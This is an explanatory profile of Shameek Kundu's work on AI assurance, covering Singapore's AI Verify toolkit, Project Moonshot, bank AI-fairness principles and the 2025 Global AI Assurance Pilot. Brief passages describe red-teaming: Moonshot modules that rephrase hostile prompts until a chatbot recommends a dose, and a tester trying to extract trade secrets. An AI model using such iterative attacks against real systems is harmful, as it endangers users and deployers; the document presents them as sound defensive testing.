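# Shameek Kundu on AI assurance and testing at Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

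## Who is Shameek Kundu, and what was the foundation he led?

Shameek Kundu is a data and artificial intelligence (AI) executive who led Singapore's AI Verify Foundation from August 2024 to September 2025. The Foundation is a non-profit that develops software for testing AI systems and supports the firms that run such tests. Its field is AI assurance, which means measuring and checking an AI system and reporting the result so that others can decide whether to trust it. Before joining, Kundu spent eleven years at a bank that used AI and also worked at a start-up that sold software for testing it, so he has known AI testing as a customer, a vendor and a public promoter. That range is the best reason to listen to him, but it also means that he had a commercial stake in AI testing before he argued for it on behalf of a government body.

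### From banking to the Foundation

Kundu was an associate partner at the consultancy McKinsey in London before he joined Standard Chartered, an international bank, in 2009, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Shameek Kundu*. He first ran technology teams there for finance, risk and compliance. He then became Group Chief Data Officer, a post he held for seven years, according to Shapefin's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer*. His responsibilities included the bank's AI strategy and the quality, ethics and cross-border handling of its data, according to FST Media's *Shameek Kundu*. During those years the bank explored using AI for lending decisions, trade finance and detecting financial crime.

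He left in 2020 and joined TruEra, a Californian company whose software tested and monitored AI models. He was its Chief Strategy Officer and Head of Financial Services and also ran its new Singapore office, as TruEra's *Shameek Kundu is now Head of Financial Services and Chief Strategy Officer* records. The OECD's *Shameek Kundu* says he "helped build" the testing business, which is a fair description of a senior hire who was not a founder. Snowflake, a cloud data company, bought TruEra in 2024.

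Alongside these jobs, he sat on the Bank of England's AI Public-PrivateForum and Singapore's advisory council on AI and data ethics. He also co-chaired the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. He co-wrote the Monetary Authority of Singapore's FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) for AI in finance, according to *Shameek KUNDU* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI).

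Kundu called his year at the Foundation the "most meaningful stint of my career so far" in a LinkedIn post that Shapefin quoted. CDO Magazine's *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank Appoints Shameek Kundu as Chief AI Officer* (2025) reported that he took up that role at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) on 23 September 2025, in charge of its AI and data agenda, and that he said he was "slightly nervous" about the move. It is unclear whether he still holds the post. ADCB's *Executive Management* now names Pedro Sousa Cardoso as Group Chief Digital and AI Officer and does not list Kundu. Cardoso had joined as Chief Digital Officer within weeks of Kundu, so the group-level AI title seems to have passed to him. But the list covers only the bank's top executives, so Kundu's absence from it is weak evidence that he has left.

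Kundu's successor at the Foundation is Lee Wan Sie, who also directs AI governance and safety at its parent body and heads policy for Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD's *Wan Sie Lee*.

### What there is to test

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to tell patients how to prepare for a procedure. The chatbot is built on a large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and it probably rents the model from a technology company. The patient deals with the application, which consists of the model, the leaflets it looks up, the standing instructions never to recommend a dose, the surrounding software, and the nurse who takes over when a question gets difficult.

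A model and the application built on it can fail separately, so a good score for the model is weak evidence that the application works well. The model might do very well on a medical exam while the chatbot tells a patient to fast for the wrong number of hours, because the software fetched a leaflet that the hospital replaced last year. Conversely, a mediocre model may do little harm in an application that passes every doubtful question to a nurse.

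Technical testing means running a system on chosen inputs and scoring its outputs. For the chatbot, a tester could submit three hundred real patient questions, have pharmacists mark the replies, and then try to persuade it to recommend a dose. Reading the hospital's AI policy and sign-off forms can reveal that nobody is responsible for updating the leaflets, but not how often the chatbot gets fasting times wrong. Assurance can draw on both test results and documents. Testing is third-party if an organisation other than the chatbot's builder or user runs it, and the Foundation now has a programme to accredit firms that offer this service.

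### The Foundation and its owner

Josephine Teo, then Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, announced the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023) describes a plan to draw on open-source programmers around the world to build testing tools that companies and regulators anywhere could use. The Foundation is a wholly owned subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that promotes and regulates Singapore's digital and media industries. The Foundation's own *About the Foundation* lists its three tasks as building a community around testing tools and standards, offering neutral ground for collaboration, and persuading more organisations to test.

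The foundation began with seven premier members: IMDA itself, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company set up by the Singapore state investor Temasek. More than 60 general members joined them, including Meta, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, according to the Tech For Good Institute's *AI Verify Foundation*. The premier list in AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* no longer includes Aicadium and has added Amazon Web Services, Dell and Resaro, a specialist AI testing firm.

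Premier members help set the direction of the tools, and several of them sell the models and cloud services that people would use the tools to examine. This is awkward for a body that aims to be neutral. Government ownership partly offsets the problem, as does the open code, which lets anyone read how a test works and object to it.

### The AI Verify toolkit

AI Verify, the older of the Foundation's two main tools, predates both the Foundation and Kundu's time there. IMDA and Singapore's data protection commission released it as a pilot in May 2022 and opened its code to the public in June 2023. It consists of a testing framework, which amounts to a long checklist, and a software toolkit that runs technical tests and assembles a report.

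AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* starts from eleven principles and breaks each into outcomes, the processes that should produce them, and the evidence a company must show. Under transparency, for instance, one outcome is that users receive accessible information about a system's purpose, limits and risks. The process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

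| Principle | What it asks for | Process checks | Technical tests in the toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People know about the AI and what it is for | 15 | No |
| Explainability | Someone can say what drove a decision | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | The system performs consistently and others can repeat the result | 10 | No |
| Safety | The system does not harm people | 17 | No |
| Security | Outsiders cannot get at the system or its data | 14 | No |
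| Robustness | The system copes with odd or hostile input | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unintentionally | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | The company controls the quality and origin of its data | 4 | No |
| Accountability | Named people answer for the system | 14 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | People can step in at the right moment | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | The system serves a wider good | 6 | No |

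There are 106 of these checks. The framework assesses eight of its eleven principles through them alone, so for most principles a company shows what it has written down and organised, and the toolkit doesn't measure how the system behaves. The transparency example shows this weakness, since a hospital could produce an excellent communication policy that no patient had understood.

Three of the principles have technical tests. To test a bank's loan model, for example, the user first supplies the model, as a saved file, a processing pipeline or a live connection, together with a test dataset. Many tests also need the true outcomes, in this case which past borrowers repaid. The toolkit then feeds the data into the model and compares the outputs, without examining the model's inner workings. The user can start the tests from a web portal or by typing a command.

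AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists eight fairness measures that compare rates across groups. One is the false negative rate. If repayment counts as the positive outcome, this is the share of good borrowers in each group whom the model wrongly marks as likely to default. If the rate is 10 percent for men and 20 percent for women, the model turns away creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. The measures can also conflict. When two groups repay at different rates, no imperfect model can equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of its "will repay" predictions at once, so someone at the bank has to choose which gap matters most.

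The explainability tests estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to a prediction. One uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a result among the players who produced it. The robustness tests alter the data, either by making small changes to a table that are meant to cause errors or by blurring an image, and compare the model's accuracy before and after. Finally, the user fills in the process checklists and picks a report template, and the software combines the answers and test scores in one document.

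When the government launched the pilot, it stated in MDDI's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and only validates what developers claim about their own systems. The Tech For Good Institute added that a tested system may still carry risks or bias. A company can therefore publish an honest report about a model that many people would think unfair. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an outside analysis, the tool's success depends on whether customers and foreign regulators come to recognise such reports, and on how much they cost to produce.

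The other limit is that the toolkit's technical tests cover only models that work on tables and images, so they can't be used on the hospital chatbot. The Foundation made two updates during Kundu's tenure. In April 2025 it merged in Veritas, the Monetary Authority's fairness and transparency checks for financial firms. On 29 May 2025 it extended the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, but this expanded the checklist without changing the toolkit's technical tests. The Foundation has a separate tool for testing LLM applications.

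### Project Moonshot

The Foundation launched Project Moonshot in May 2024, three months before Kundu arrived. It combines benchmarking and red-teaming. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses.

A user first connects Moonshot to the model or application they want to test. According to the AI Verify Foundation's documentation, an access key is enough for models from large providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For an application on the user's own server, someone must write a connector, a short piece of code that passes prompts to the application and returns its replies. A hospital that enters only its OpenAI key will test OpenAI's model without the hospital's own leaflets and instructions.

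Next the user picks a "cookbook", a bundle of ready-made tests that Moonshot's developers call recipes. Each recipe contains questions with correct answers, a template for putting the questions to the application, and a metric for scoring its replies. In one example from the AI Verify Foundation, the application must judge whether it is true or false that nasi lemak, a Malay coconut rice dish, is Indian. Other sets cover Tamil and medical knowledge, and Singapore's government technology agency contributed a tool that detects vulgar Singlish, the local variety of English, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*.

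For red-teaming, the user opens a session and sends hostile prompts to one or several applications side by side. People are slow at inventing such prompts, so Moonshot includes attack modules that generate them. A tester of the hospital chatbot might start with a plain request for a dose and let a module rephrase it until the chatbot provides one or the module runs out of attempts.

The results come as a web page with interactive charts and as a raw data file. The Foundation sensibly recommends reading scores with confidence intervals and going through the failures by hand. An application that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so one that answers 93 correctly may be no better. With 1,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about two points. Readers also can't tell from a score of 90 percent whether the ten wrong answers were about rice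 dishes or fasting before surgery.

Moonshot now exists in two versions. The original, AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023), has a web interface. In early 2026 its listing showed version 0.7.6, still labelled beta, with the latest recorded code change on 3 February. The newer version, IMDA's *moonshot cicd*, is a general release for software teams that want the tests to run automatically whenever they update an application. It writes its results to a data file, which a separate program can combine with the generative AI checklist in a summary report.

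The general release tests for four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. These come from IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines whose tests IMDA is adding to Moonshot in stages. The Foundation's account of the Starter Kit also includes bias in decision-making, which is not among the four. A larger gap is that the first tests suit systems that take a question and return an answer. If the hospital let its chatbot book appointments or change patient records, those tests would not show whether it did so correctly, and the hospital would have to write its own. It would also need its own tests for specialist knowledge, because no general question set contains one hospital's fasting rules.

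Kundu has said little on record about open tools. His SCAI biography, from April 2025, describes his work as building up open-source testing tools and assurance providers together. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists improvements to Moonshot among the aims of the pilot that the Foundation ran that year with real applications. He was more direct about the limits of automated testing, though the Foundation gives away software for it. Asked about the pilot, he said testing still needed human experts because "the technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust," in remarks carried by EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

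## What did he argue about trustworthy AI in banks?

Kundu argued that banks used AI in many places but got little out of it because people did not trust the models. He proposed testing and monitoring models as systematically as software firms test their code. He made this case in articles and interviews from about 2021, when he worked for TruEra. Its roots go back to 2018, when he was at Standard Chartered and helped write Singapore's principles for AI in finance.

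### The FEAT principles

In April 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, named a committee to draft guidance on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Kundu was one of its ten members, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore And Financial Industry To Develop Guidance* (2018). Six of the ten, including him, worked for banks, an insurer or the stock exchange, so the industry had a large role in writing its own guidance. MAS published the guidance that November.

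It consists of 14 short statements, which ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reproduces in full. Under fairness, a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan should not systematically disadvantage any person or group unless it can justify doing so. It should also be able to justify using personal attributes such as age, and should regularly check its data and models for errors and unintended bias. Under ethics, the model's decisions should fit the bank's own code of conduct and meet at least the standard the bank sets for human decisions.

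Accountability covers both the bank's internal controls and its dealings with customers. Someone with authority should approve the model, the board should know about it, and the bank should answer for models it buys as well as those it builds. A rejected applicant should be able to appeal and supply further information. Transparency means telling customers that the bank uses AI and, if they ask, explaining which data affected the decision, how the data affected it, and what consequences the decision may have.

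OpenGov Asia reported that MAS did not intend the principles to be prescriptive, so they were not binding. Banks also had to make the hardest judgements themselves. Two banks could disagree about whether a disadvantage was "justified" and both believe they complied. A bank with a weak code of conduct could easily satisfy the first ethics statement.

### Veritas: from principles to checks

MAS set up the Veritas consortium in 2019 to work out how a bank could put the principles into practice. Its first product was a method for assessing fairness, with worked examples in credit scoring and marketing. McCalman (2021), a member of the team that wrote the method, described it in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*.

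The people responsible for a system answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor judges the answers. The questions fall into five parts, which Li (2021) listed: the system's purpose, bias in its data and models, the disadvantage it causes, the reasons for using personal attributes, and the plan for monitoring it. A large bank may have hundreds of models, so riskier systems get a fuller assessment.

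Like AI Verify, the method lets the user set the ethical standard. The bank states its own fairness goal and supplies evidence that the system meets it, but the assessor can't settle whether the goal was right. McCalman argued that banks should share parts of their assessments so that regulators, ethics panels and the public could criticise the goals too. This is reasonable, but it relies on banks volunteering sensitive information. The consortium ran into this problem and used synthetic and open data in its published case studies to protect confidential details, while member banks assessed similar real systems in private.

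By February 2022 the consortium had 27 members and had published methods for all four principles, along with free software that automated the fairness measures, according to Mondo Visione (2022). The Foundation later merged this software into AI Verify. Standard Chartered, HSBC and TruEra developed the transparency method, which helps a firm decide how much explanation a model needs. Kundu had moved from Standard Chartered to TruEra, which sold software to solve the problem that the method addressed.

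### Wide but shallow

In *Trustworthy AI in Capital Markets*, an undated article from about 2021, Kundu listed uses of AI ranging from spotting market abuse to reading contracts and timing trades. Yet he called adoption "often shallow", because few firms ran models at a scale that made much difference to profits. He put this down largely to a lack of trust. Staff found AI models harder to understand than older statistical ones, and so harder to justify to clients and regulators. The models could also be unreliable if the historical data behind them was poor. His view had changed little by February 2024, when Citi's *Building Trust in AI for Large-Scale Adoption in Financial Services* summarised him as calling adoption "widespread, shallow, and inconsequential".

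The article gives no figures showing that distrust was the main obstacle, and Kundu pointed to another. In a podcast interview from about 2021, reported in WatersTechnology's *Former Standard Chartered CDO details AI in capital markets and regulators’ approach*, he said that few firms had a mature plan for the data and infrastructure that AI needs. Without such a plan, a bank could be unable to run its models at scale even if it fully trusted them.

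His remedy was to manage what he called "AI quality". Banks, he wrote, were building AI models the way programmers built software in the 1980s, without tools for systematic testing and monitoring. Accuracy on past data was only one part of quality. A good model should also have learned sensible relationships, give similar answers to similar inputs, stay reliable as conditions change, and use data that represents the people it will score. Kundu wanted banks to check these things during development, during validation (when a separate team reviews the model before launch), and after launch.

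Kundu (2021) proposed a larger job for compliance staff in *How Compliance Professionals Should Shape AI Regulations in Finance*, published that July. He wanted the teams that validate models to add checks for bias and explainability, and compliance teams to review whether existing rules on treating customers fairly were still enough. He preferred to build these checks and reviews into a bank's existing risk controls instead of adding a separate set for AI. He didn't expect everyone to become a data scientist, but they needed to be able to "ask the right questions". Despite its title, the article is mostly about shaping rules inside the bank, with little on how to influence regulators.

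Financial technology start-ups usually lack such teams. In *TruEra*, another undated article from those years, Kundu suggested that they automate much of the checking and have human experts review the results and act on them. He made a similar point about generative AI in 2025, when he warned against trusting automated tests blindly.

### Explaining a score

Kundu's argument relies mostly on two techniques that he did not invent. The first is explainability, for which a bank can use Shapley values, as AI Verify does. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953.

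Suppose a credit model gives a typical applicant a score of 600. Maria, who has a higher income and more debt, gets 560. To find out how much each fact contributed, the software starts with the typical applicant and swaps in Maria's details one at a time. With her income alone the score is 640, and with her debt alone it is 540.

| Order of swapping | Effect of income | Effect of debt | Total change |
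|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 600 to 640: +40 | 640 to 560: −80 | −40 |
| Debt, then income | 540 to 560: +20 | 600 to 540: −60 | −40 |
| Average | +30 | −70 | −40 |

The order matters because, in this model, a high income helps less when the applicant also has heavy debts. Averaging over both orders gives income a contribution of +30 and debt −70, which together put Maria 40 points below the typical applicant. Ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually estimates the averages or uses mathematical shortcuts.

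The bank can now tell Maria that her debt lowered her score, but the explanation doesn't show that the score was right or that the model is fair. If the bank's records include a loan she has already repaid, the method will still attribute −70 points to debt and the points will still add up. A model that isn't given an applicant's sex may still score women lower for career breaks, and the explanation will list the career break without mentioning sex. The bank has to compare results for men and women to find that pattern, and then someone has to decide whether the bank can justify the difference.

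Kundu wanted experts to use explanations to judge whether a model had learned sensible relationships, but he did not claim that explanations were enough. He treated bias as a separate check, asking, "Do women get better car insurance rates? If so, is that justified?" TruEra likewise called explainability "necessary but not sufficient" in *Trust in the quality of machine learning models is key*. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice it depends on the experts, who may accept a wrong score because the explanation sounds plausible.

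A stricter option would be to allow only models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees. Asked about this in the WatersTechnology interview, Kundu said there was "a place for both kinds of models", because no readable model then came close to the best systems for images, text or speech. He also described a compromise that some banks and asset managers had adopted. They used a complex model to find factors that might matter, had people examine each one, and put only the factors they could justify into a simpler model that made the decision.

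### Watching a live model

The second technique is monitoring, which means checking whether a model still works after launch. A model might stop working because of data drift, a change over time in the inputs it receives. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (2022) describes how such changes can gradually make predictions worse.

A bank might train its loan model mostly on people with monthly salaries. In that data, irregular pay often means that someone has lost a job, so the model learns to treat it as a warning sign. It might be right about 95 percent of salaried applicants but only 70 percent of freelancers, whose pay is irregular even when business is good. While freelancers make up a tenth of applicants, the model is right 92.5 percent of the time. If the bank then launches a phone app that attracts enough freelancers to make up half of all applicants, accuracy falls to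 82.5 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

The bank may not notice for a year or more, because borrowers take time to default, and it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Monitoring software therefore also compares today's applicants with those in the training data. It could alert the bank within weeks, because the share of applicants with irregular pay had jumped.

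An alert alone isn't enough to decide what to do next. In the slides *AI Monitoring & Explainability*, TruEra co-founder Datta (2022) pointed out that some drift does no harm and that retraining the model is not always the right fix. For instance, if a software fault had deleted applicants' incomes, retraining would only fit the model to the broken data. Kundu gave the example of a fraud model that suddenly raises fewer alerts. Fraud may have fallen, or criminals may have found a method that the model misses, and someone has to find out which.

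### A seller's argument

Kundu's diagnosis closely matched his employer's sales pitch. TruEra's *Trustworthy AI in banking* named model quality and trustworthiness as a key barrier to AI in banks, and offered software for developing, validating and monitoring models. Standard Chartered was a TruEra customer, according to The Innovator. Kundu gave his TruEra job title in his articles but did not discuss the conflict of interest.

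The problem was recognised before he had a product to sell, though. The FEAT principles called for regular reviews of data and models two years before he joined TruEra, and banks had long employed teams to validate their statistical models. His commercial interest gives more reason to doubt his emphasis on distrust, for which he offered little evidence, and on software as the solution. A simpler model, or none, is sometimes the better choice, and he acknowledged in the WatersTechnology interview that firms should also ask why they were using AI at all.

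### What financial regulators expect

In *AI Regulation in Finance*, Kundu (2022) wrote that as of February 2022 no major financial regulator had issued regulations specifically for AI. Regulators had mostly published guidance, held consultations and clarified how existing rules applied. He found that they largely agreed on their aims: reliable models, no unfair bias, decisions that a bank could explain, openness with customers, and clear responsibility, including for models bought from outside. He expected regulators to adjust existing rules over the next two years rather than write new ones for AI.

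That forecast held in Singapore for the two years, but MAS has since gone further. From November 2025 to January 2026, it consulted on draft AI guidelines meant to complement the FEAT principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. The draft called for board oversight, a list of all the AI a firm uses, risk assessments, and controls at every stage from data handling to testing and human oversight, MLex (2025) reported. In March 2026, MAS also published a practical handbook it had developed with a consortium of 24 firms.

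MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that they cover every financial institution and every form of AI, and that MAS expects firms to manage risks throughout a system's life in proportion to how serious those risks are. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that firms also remain accountable for AI that other companies supply. Banks therefore have a reason to test vendors' models themselves or pay someone else to.

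These guidelines are not legislation, and firms have time to prepare. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls, the part closest to Kundu's argument, apply from 7 October 2028. Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will also consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision.

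Other authorities have taken different approaches. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and sets binding requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. This is much closer to what Kundu had predicted than the EU's approach is.

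## What did the Global AI Assurance Pilot test, and what did it find?

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, six months after Kundu joined the Foundation. The pilot paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist firms that tested their applications. It produced a useful account of how people test these applications and what difficulties they have. There is much less public evidence about how well the applications worked, because the participants kept their results confidential.

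### Safe model, unreliable application

The pilot started from the claim that an application can be unreliable even if the model inside it is safe. The AI Verify Foundation gave two reasons in the pilot's main report, published while Kundu was in charge. First, the tolerable error rate depends on the use. An invented detail that wastes an employee's time on an internal helpdesk could harm a patient in a hospital. Second, the data, software and procedures around the model can also fail.

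Suppose the hospital chatbot fetches the right leaflet for 95 percent of questions, and the model reads the right leaflet correctly 98 percent of the time. Only about 93 percent of questions then get a correct answer from the right leaflet. Testing the model alone would show 98 percent accuracy but would not detect the search errors, which are more common.

Academics and technology companies had mostly tested models, and the Foundation wanted to shift attention to complete applications. It hoped to make generative AI "boringly predictable" (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Assurance Roundtable*, 2025).

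### Who took part

Organisations signed up in February, the testers worked in March and April, and the Foundation published its findings on 29 May. Seventeen deployers and 16 testing firms took part, about half from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the United States. The deployers included Changi Airport, the bank UOB, and Standard Chartered, Kundu's former employer. Some deployers had already chosen a tester, and the Foundation found partners for others. Five of the 17 had built their applications for business clients to use, so they were vendors as well as deployers.

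Each application had to use an LLM or a similar model that also handles images or sound. It also had to be live or meant to go live, which ruled out experiments. An outside firm had to run technical tests on the application itself. The AI Verify Foundation described 16 of the 17 as live, but seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

Fifteen applications summarised text, 13 looked up documents before answering and 12 extracted data from documents. Many did more than one of these. Ten served specialist staff, two served all staff and five served the public. Twelve had a person in the workflow, such as a bank's relationship manager who uses the application to draft emails to clients.

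Many pairs of deployers and testers spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks. The Foundation and IMDA wanted to know which risks worried the deployers, how the testers designed their tests and what both sides learned, but they did not ask to see the scores.

### Choosing what to test and how to measure it

The AI Verify Foundation divided test design into four choices: the risk, the metric, the test data and the evaluator (the person or tool that scores the outputs).

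Inaccuracy was the most common priority, with 15 applications. Breaches of industry rules and unsafe content followed with nine each, then unfair bias and damage to reputation with five each. Some pairs, such as PwC and Standard Chartered, started with a long list of known risks and rated each one. Others began by asking what would hurt the deployer or its users most. The testing firm AIDX did this with Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities. They concentrated on replies that might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. The second approach is quicker, but a regulated company may later have to justify the risks it left out.

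Testers used metrics to measure the chosen risks. For MIND Interview, which screens job candidates, Fairly AI used impact ratios. These compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio is 0.75. The worry with Changi Airport's chatbot was that it might refuse too many requests, so its testers measured how many of the refused requests it should have answered.

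Metrics with the same name can measure different things. A "faithfulness" score may count statements that the source document supports, or statements that it doesn't contradict. Suppose a leaflet says only that patients should fast for six hours, and a chatbot adds that they may drink black coffee. The reply passes under the second definition because the leaflet doesn't contradict the advice about coffee, but a hospital would want it to fail, as it does under the first. The Foundation therefore advised deployers to have subject experts approve the exact definition of each metric.

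### Finding test data

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty. The next most common were problems with access to the application and with confidentiality, which affected five pairs each. A company that has just launched a chatbot has few records of what people ask it, and privacy rules may prevent the company from sharing them.

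The testers found several ways around this. They ran ready-made benchmarks for general risks, such as toxic language, on five applications. For a road safety chatbot, Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot relied on. Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for Tookitaki's money-laundering assistant and altered them, for example by deleting values or inserting wrong numbers. Guardrails AI invented types of airport visitor and generated many questions they might ask. Others used hostile prompts. Vulcan, for example, tried to get a manufacturer's chatbot to reveal trade secrets.

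The main report is inconsistent about how common some of these methods were:

| What the AI Verify Foundation counted | Figure in the text | Figure in the chart or table |
|---|---|---|
| Most common kind of test data | Data specific to the use case | Simulated scenarios (10), then data specific to the use case (9) |
| Use of human evaluators | 13 | 14 |
| Use of LLM judges | 14 | 13 |
| Use of fixed rules for marking | 10 | 9 |

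The discrepancies are small. In either set of figures, most of the testing involved both human experts and LLM judges.

### Inside a hospital's application

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, provided the clearest example of why testers should look inside an application. Its software reads reports on colonoscopies and the tissue samples that doctors take during them. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and uses a US guideline to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital hoped eventually to run the software without someone checking every output.

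Before the pilot, the hospital scored the finished summaries with a popular open-source metric. Such a metric may weight every statement equally, so a summary with nine of ten statements right could score 90 percent even if the wrong one was the number of polyps.

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe added checks at earlier steps. SoftServe compared the extracted facts and the final recommendation with answers from medical experts. It also coded the guideline as a decision tree and ran the application's extracted facts through it to see whether they led to the application's recommendation.

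A simplified example shows what the extra checks add. Suppose the guideline tells patients to return in three years if they have at least five adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous) or any adenoma 10 mm or larger, and in seven years otherwise. All three patients below should return in three years.

| Patient | True findings | Facts the application extracts | What the decision tree gives for those facts | What the application recommends |
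|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six adenomas, largest 12 mm | Six adenomas, largest 8 mm | Three years | Three years |
| B | One adenoma, 12 mm | One adenoma, 8 mm | Seven years | Seven years |
| C | One adenoma, 12 mm | One adenoma, 12 mm | Three years | Seven years |

Someone who checked only the recommendations would pass A and fail B and C, and would miss that the application made the same reading error for A as for B. A got the right advice only because six adenomas were enough to trigger the earlier visit. For C, the application read the report correctly but misapplied the guideline. The hospital would need to improve how the application extracts facts to fix A and B, and its instructions about the guideline to fix C.

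SoftServe did find cases like A, where the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong. It also reported that extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. It suggested that the application quote the passage behind each fact so a doctor could check it quickly, and that it send doubtful cases to a person.

The work used about 100 old reports and took around 30 hours. The coded guideline left out some unusual cases, and SoftServe planned to check whether the experts' reference answers were internally consistent but did not get to it. The scores are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much better the new method was than the old one.

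### Why LLM judges need checking

Fixed rules work well for checking facts such as the size of a polyp, but they are little use for deciding whether a reply is polite or a translation reads naturally. Human experts are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of replies, so testers often use an LLM as a judge. They give it the question, the application's reply and a description of a good answer, sometimes with an example, and ask it to assess the reply.

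Leigh Bates of PwC, which sells such tools, described the advantages and risks in a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report. An LLM judge is fast and doesn't get tired, but its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its instructions, and its reasoning is hard to audit. It may also be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application it is judging, although Bates had not seen this in PwC's work.

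The remedy is to calibrate the judge by having experts mark a sample of the same replies and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose experts find 30 wrong answers among 300. The judge flags 35, but only 20 of those are wrong, so it has missed ten errors and raised 15 false alarms. It still agrees with the experts on 275 of the 300 replies, or 92 percent. A judge that approved every reply would agree with them on 90 percent. Because overall agreement can be high even when the judge misses many errors, testers need to look at which errors it misses.

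In another guest article, Shahul E.S., a co-founder of the testing company Ragas, says experts should also write down why a reply fails. The tester can then use those reasons to improve the judge's instructions. This takes a lot of the experts' time, and the Foundation found that organisations underestimated how much expert time they would need.

### What a few hundred tests can prove

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but not to rule out rare ones.

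Suppose an application answers 300 test questions without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit, so 100 tests without a failure would only put the rate below about 3 percent. Even 1 percent could be too high for a busy service, since a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would give about 100 bad answers daily.

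In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's report, Guardrails AI co-founder Safeer Mohiuddin underestimated how many prompts it takes to catch a rare failure. He wrote that about 10,000 prompts for each type of risk are enough to catch, with 99.99 percent confidence, a failure that occurs on 0.01 percent of prompts. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 63 percent for 10,000 prompts. Reaching 99.99 percent takes about 92,000 prompts.

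The correction strengthens his argument that testers can't find rare failures by brute force and should look for them where they are likely to occur. His company did this for Changi Airport using simulated visitors.

These calculations are also valid only if the tests are independent and representative of real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may be little more informative than a single test. Hostile prompts are deliberately unrepresentative, so a 20 percent success rate among them doesn't mean that ordinary users will get bad answers 20 percent of the time. Similarly, 300 good answers to ordinary questions don't show that the application would withstand an attacker.

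### How far to trust the findings

Confidentiality probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it limits what others can learn from the pilot. The Foundation could report that testers valued simulation or expert review, but it published no scores showing which method found the most faults. Changi Airport's two testers did different jobs, so their work could not show whether two firms would reach the same verdict on the same application. Participants asked for standards that would make results comparable.

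The participants were also volunteers. Companies that let outsiders examine their chatbots are probably more careful than most, so the difficulties may be worse elsewhere. The testers had an interest in concluding that testing needs specialist skill, and one of the pilot's declared aims was to lay the foundations for a market in their services. This is a good reason to be wary of the general enthusiasm for outside testing, but it casts less doubt on the specific problems the testers described, such as the shortage of test data, which made their own work harder.

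The metrics that the AI Verify Foundation gave as examples also leave out the people who use the applications. Twelve of the 17 applications had a person in the workflow, but the metrics all measure the software's output, and none measures how often a doctor or banker notices a bad output before acting on it. A mediocre application may be safe enough if reviewers catch nearly every mistake, but reviewers who approve whatever appears on the screen offer little protection.

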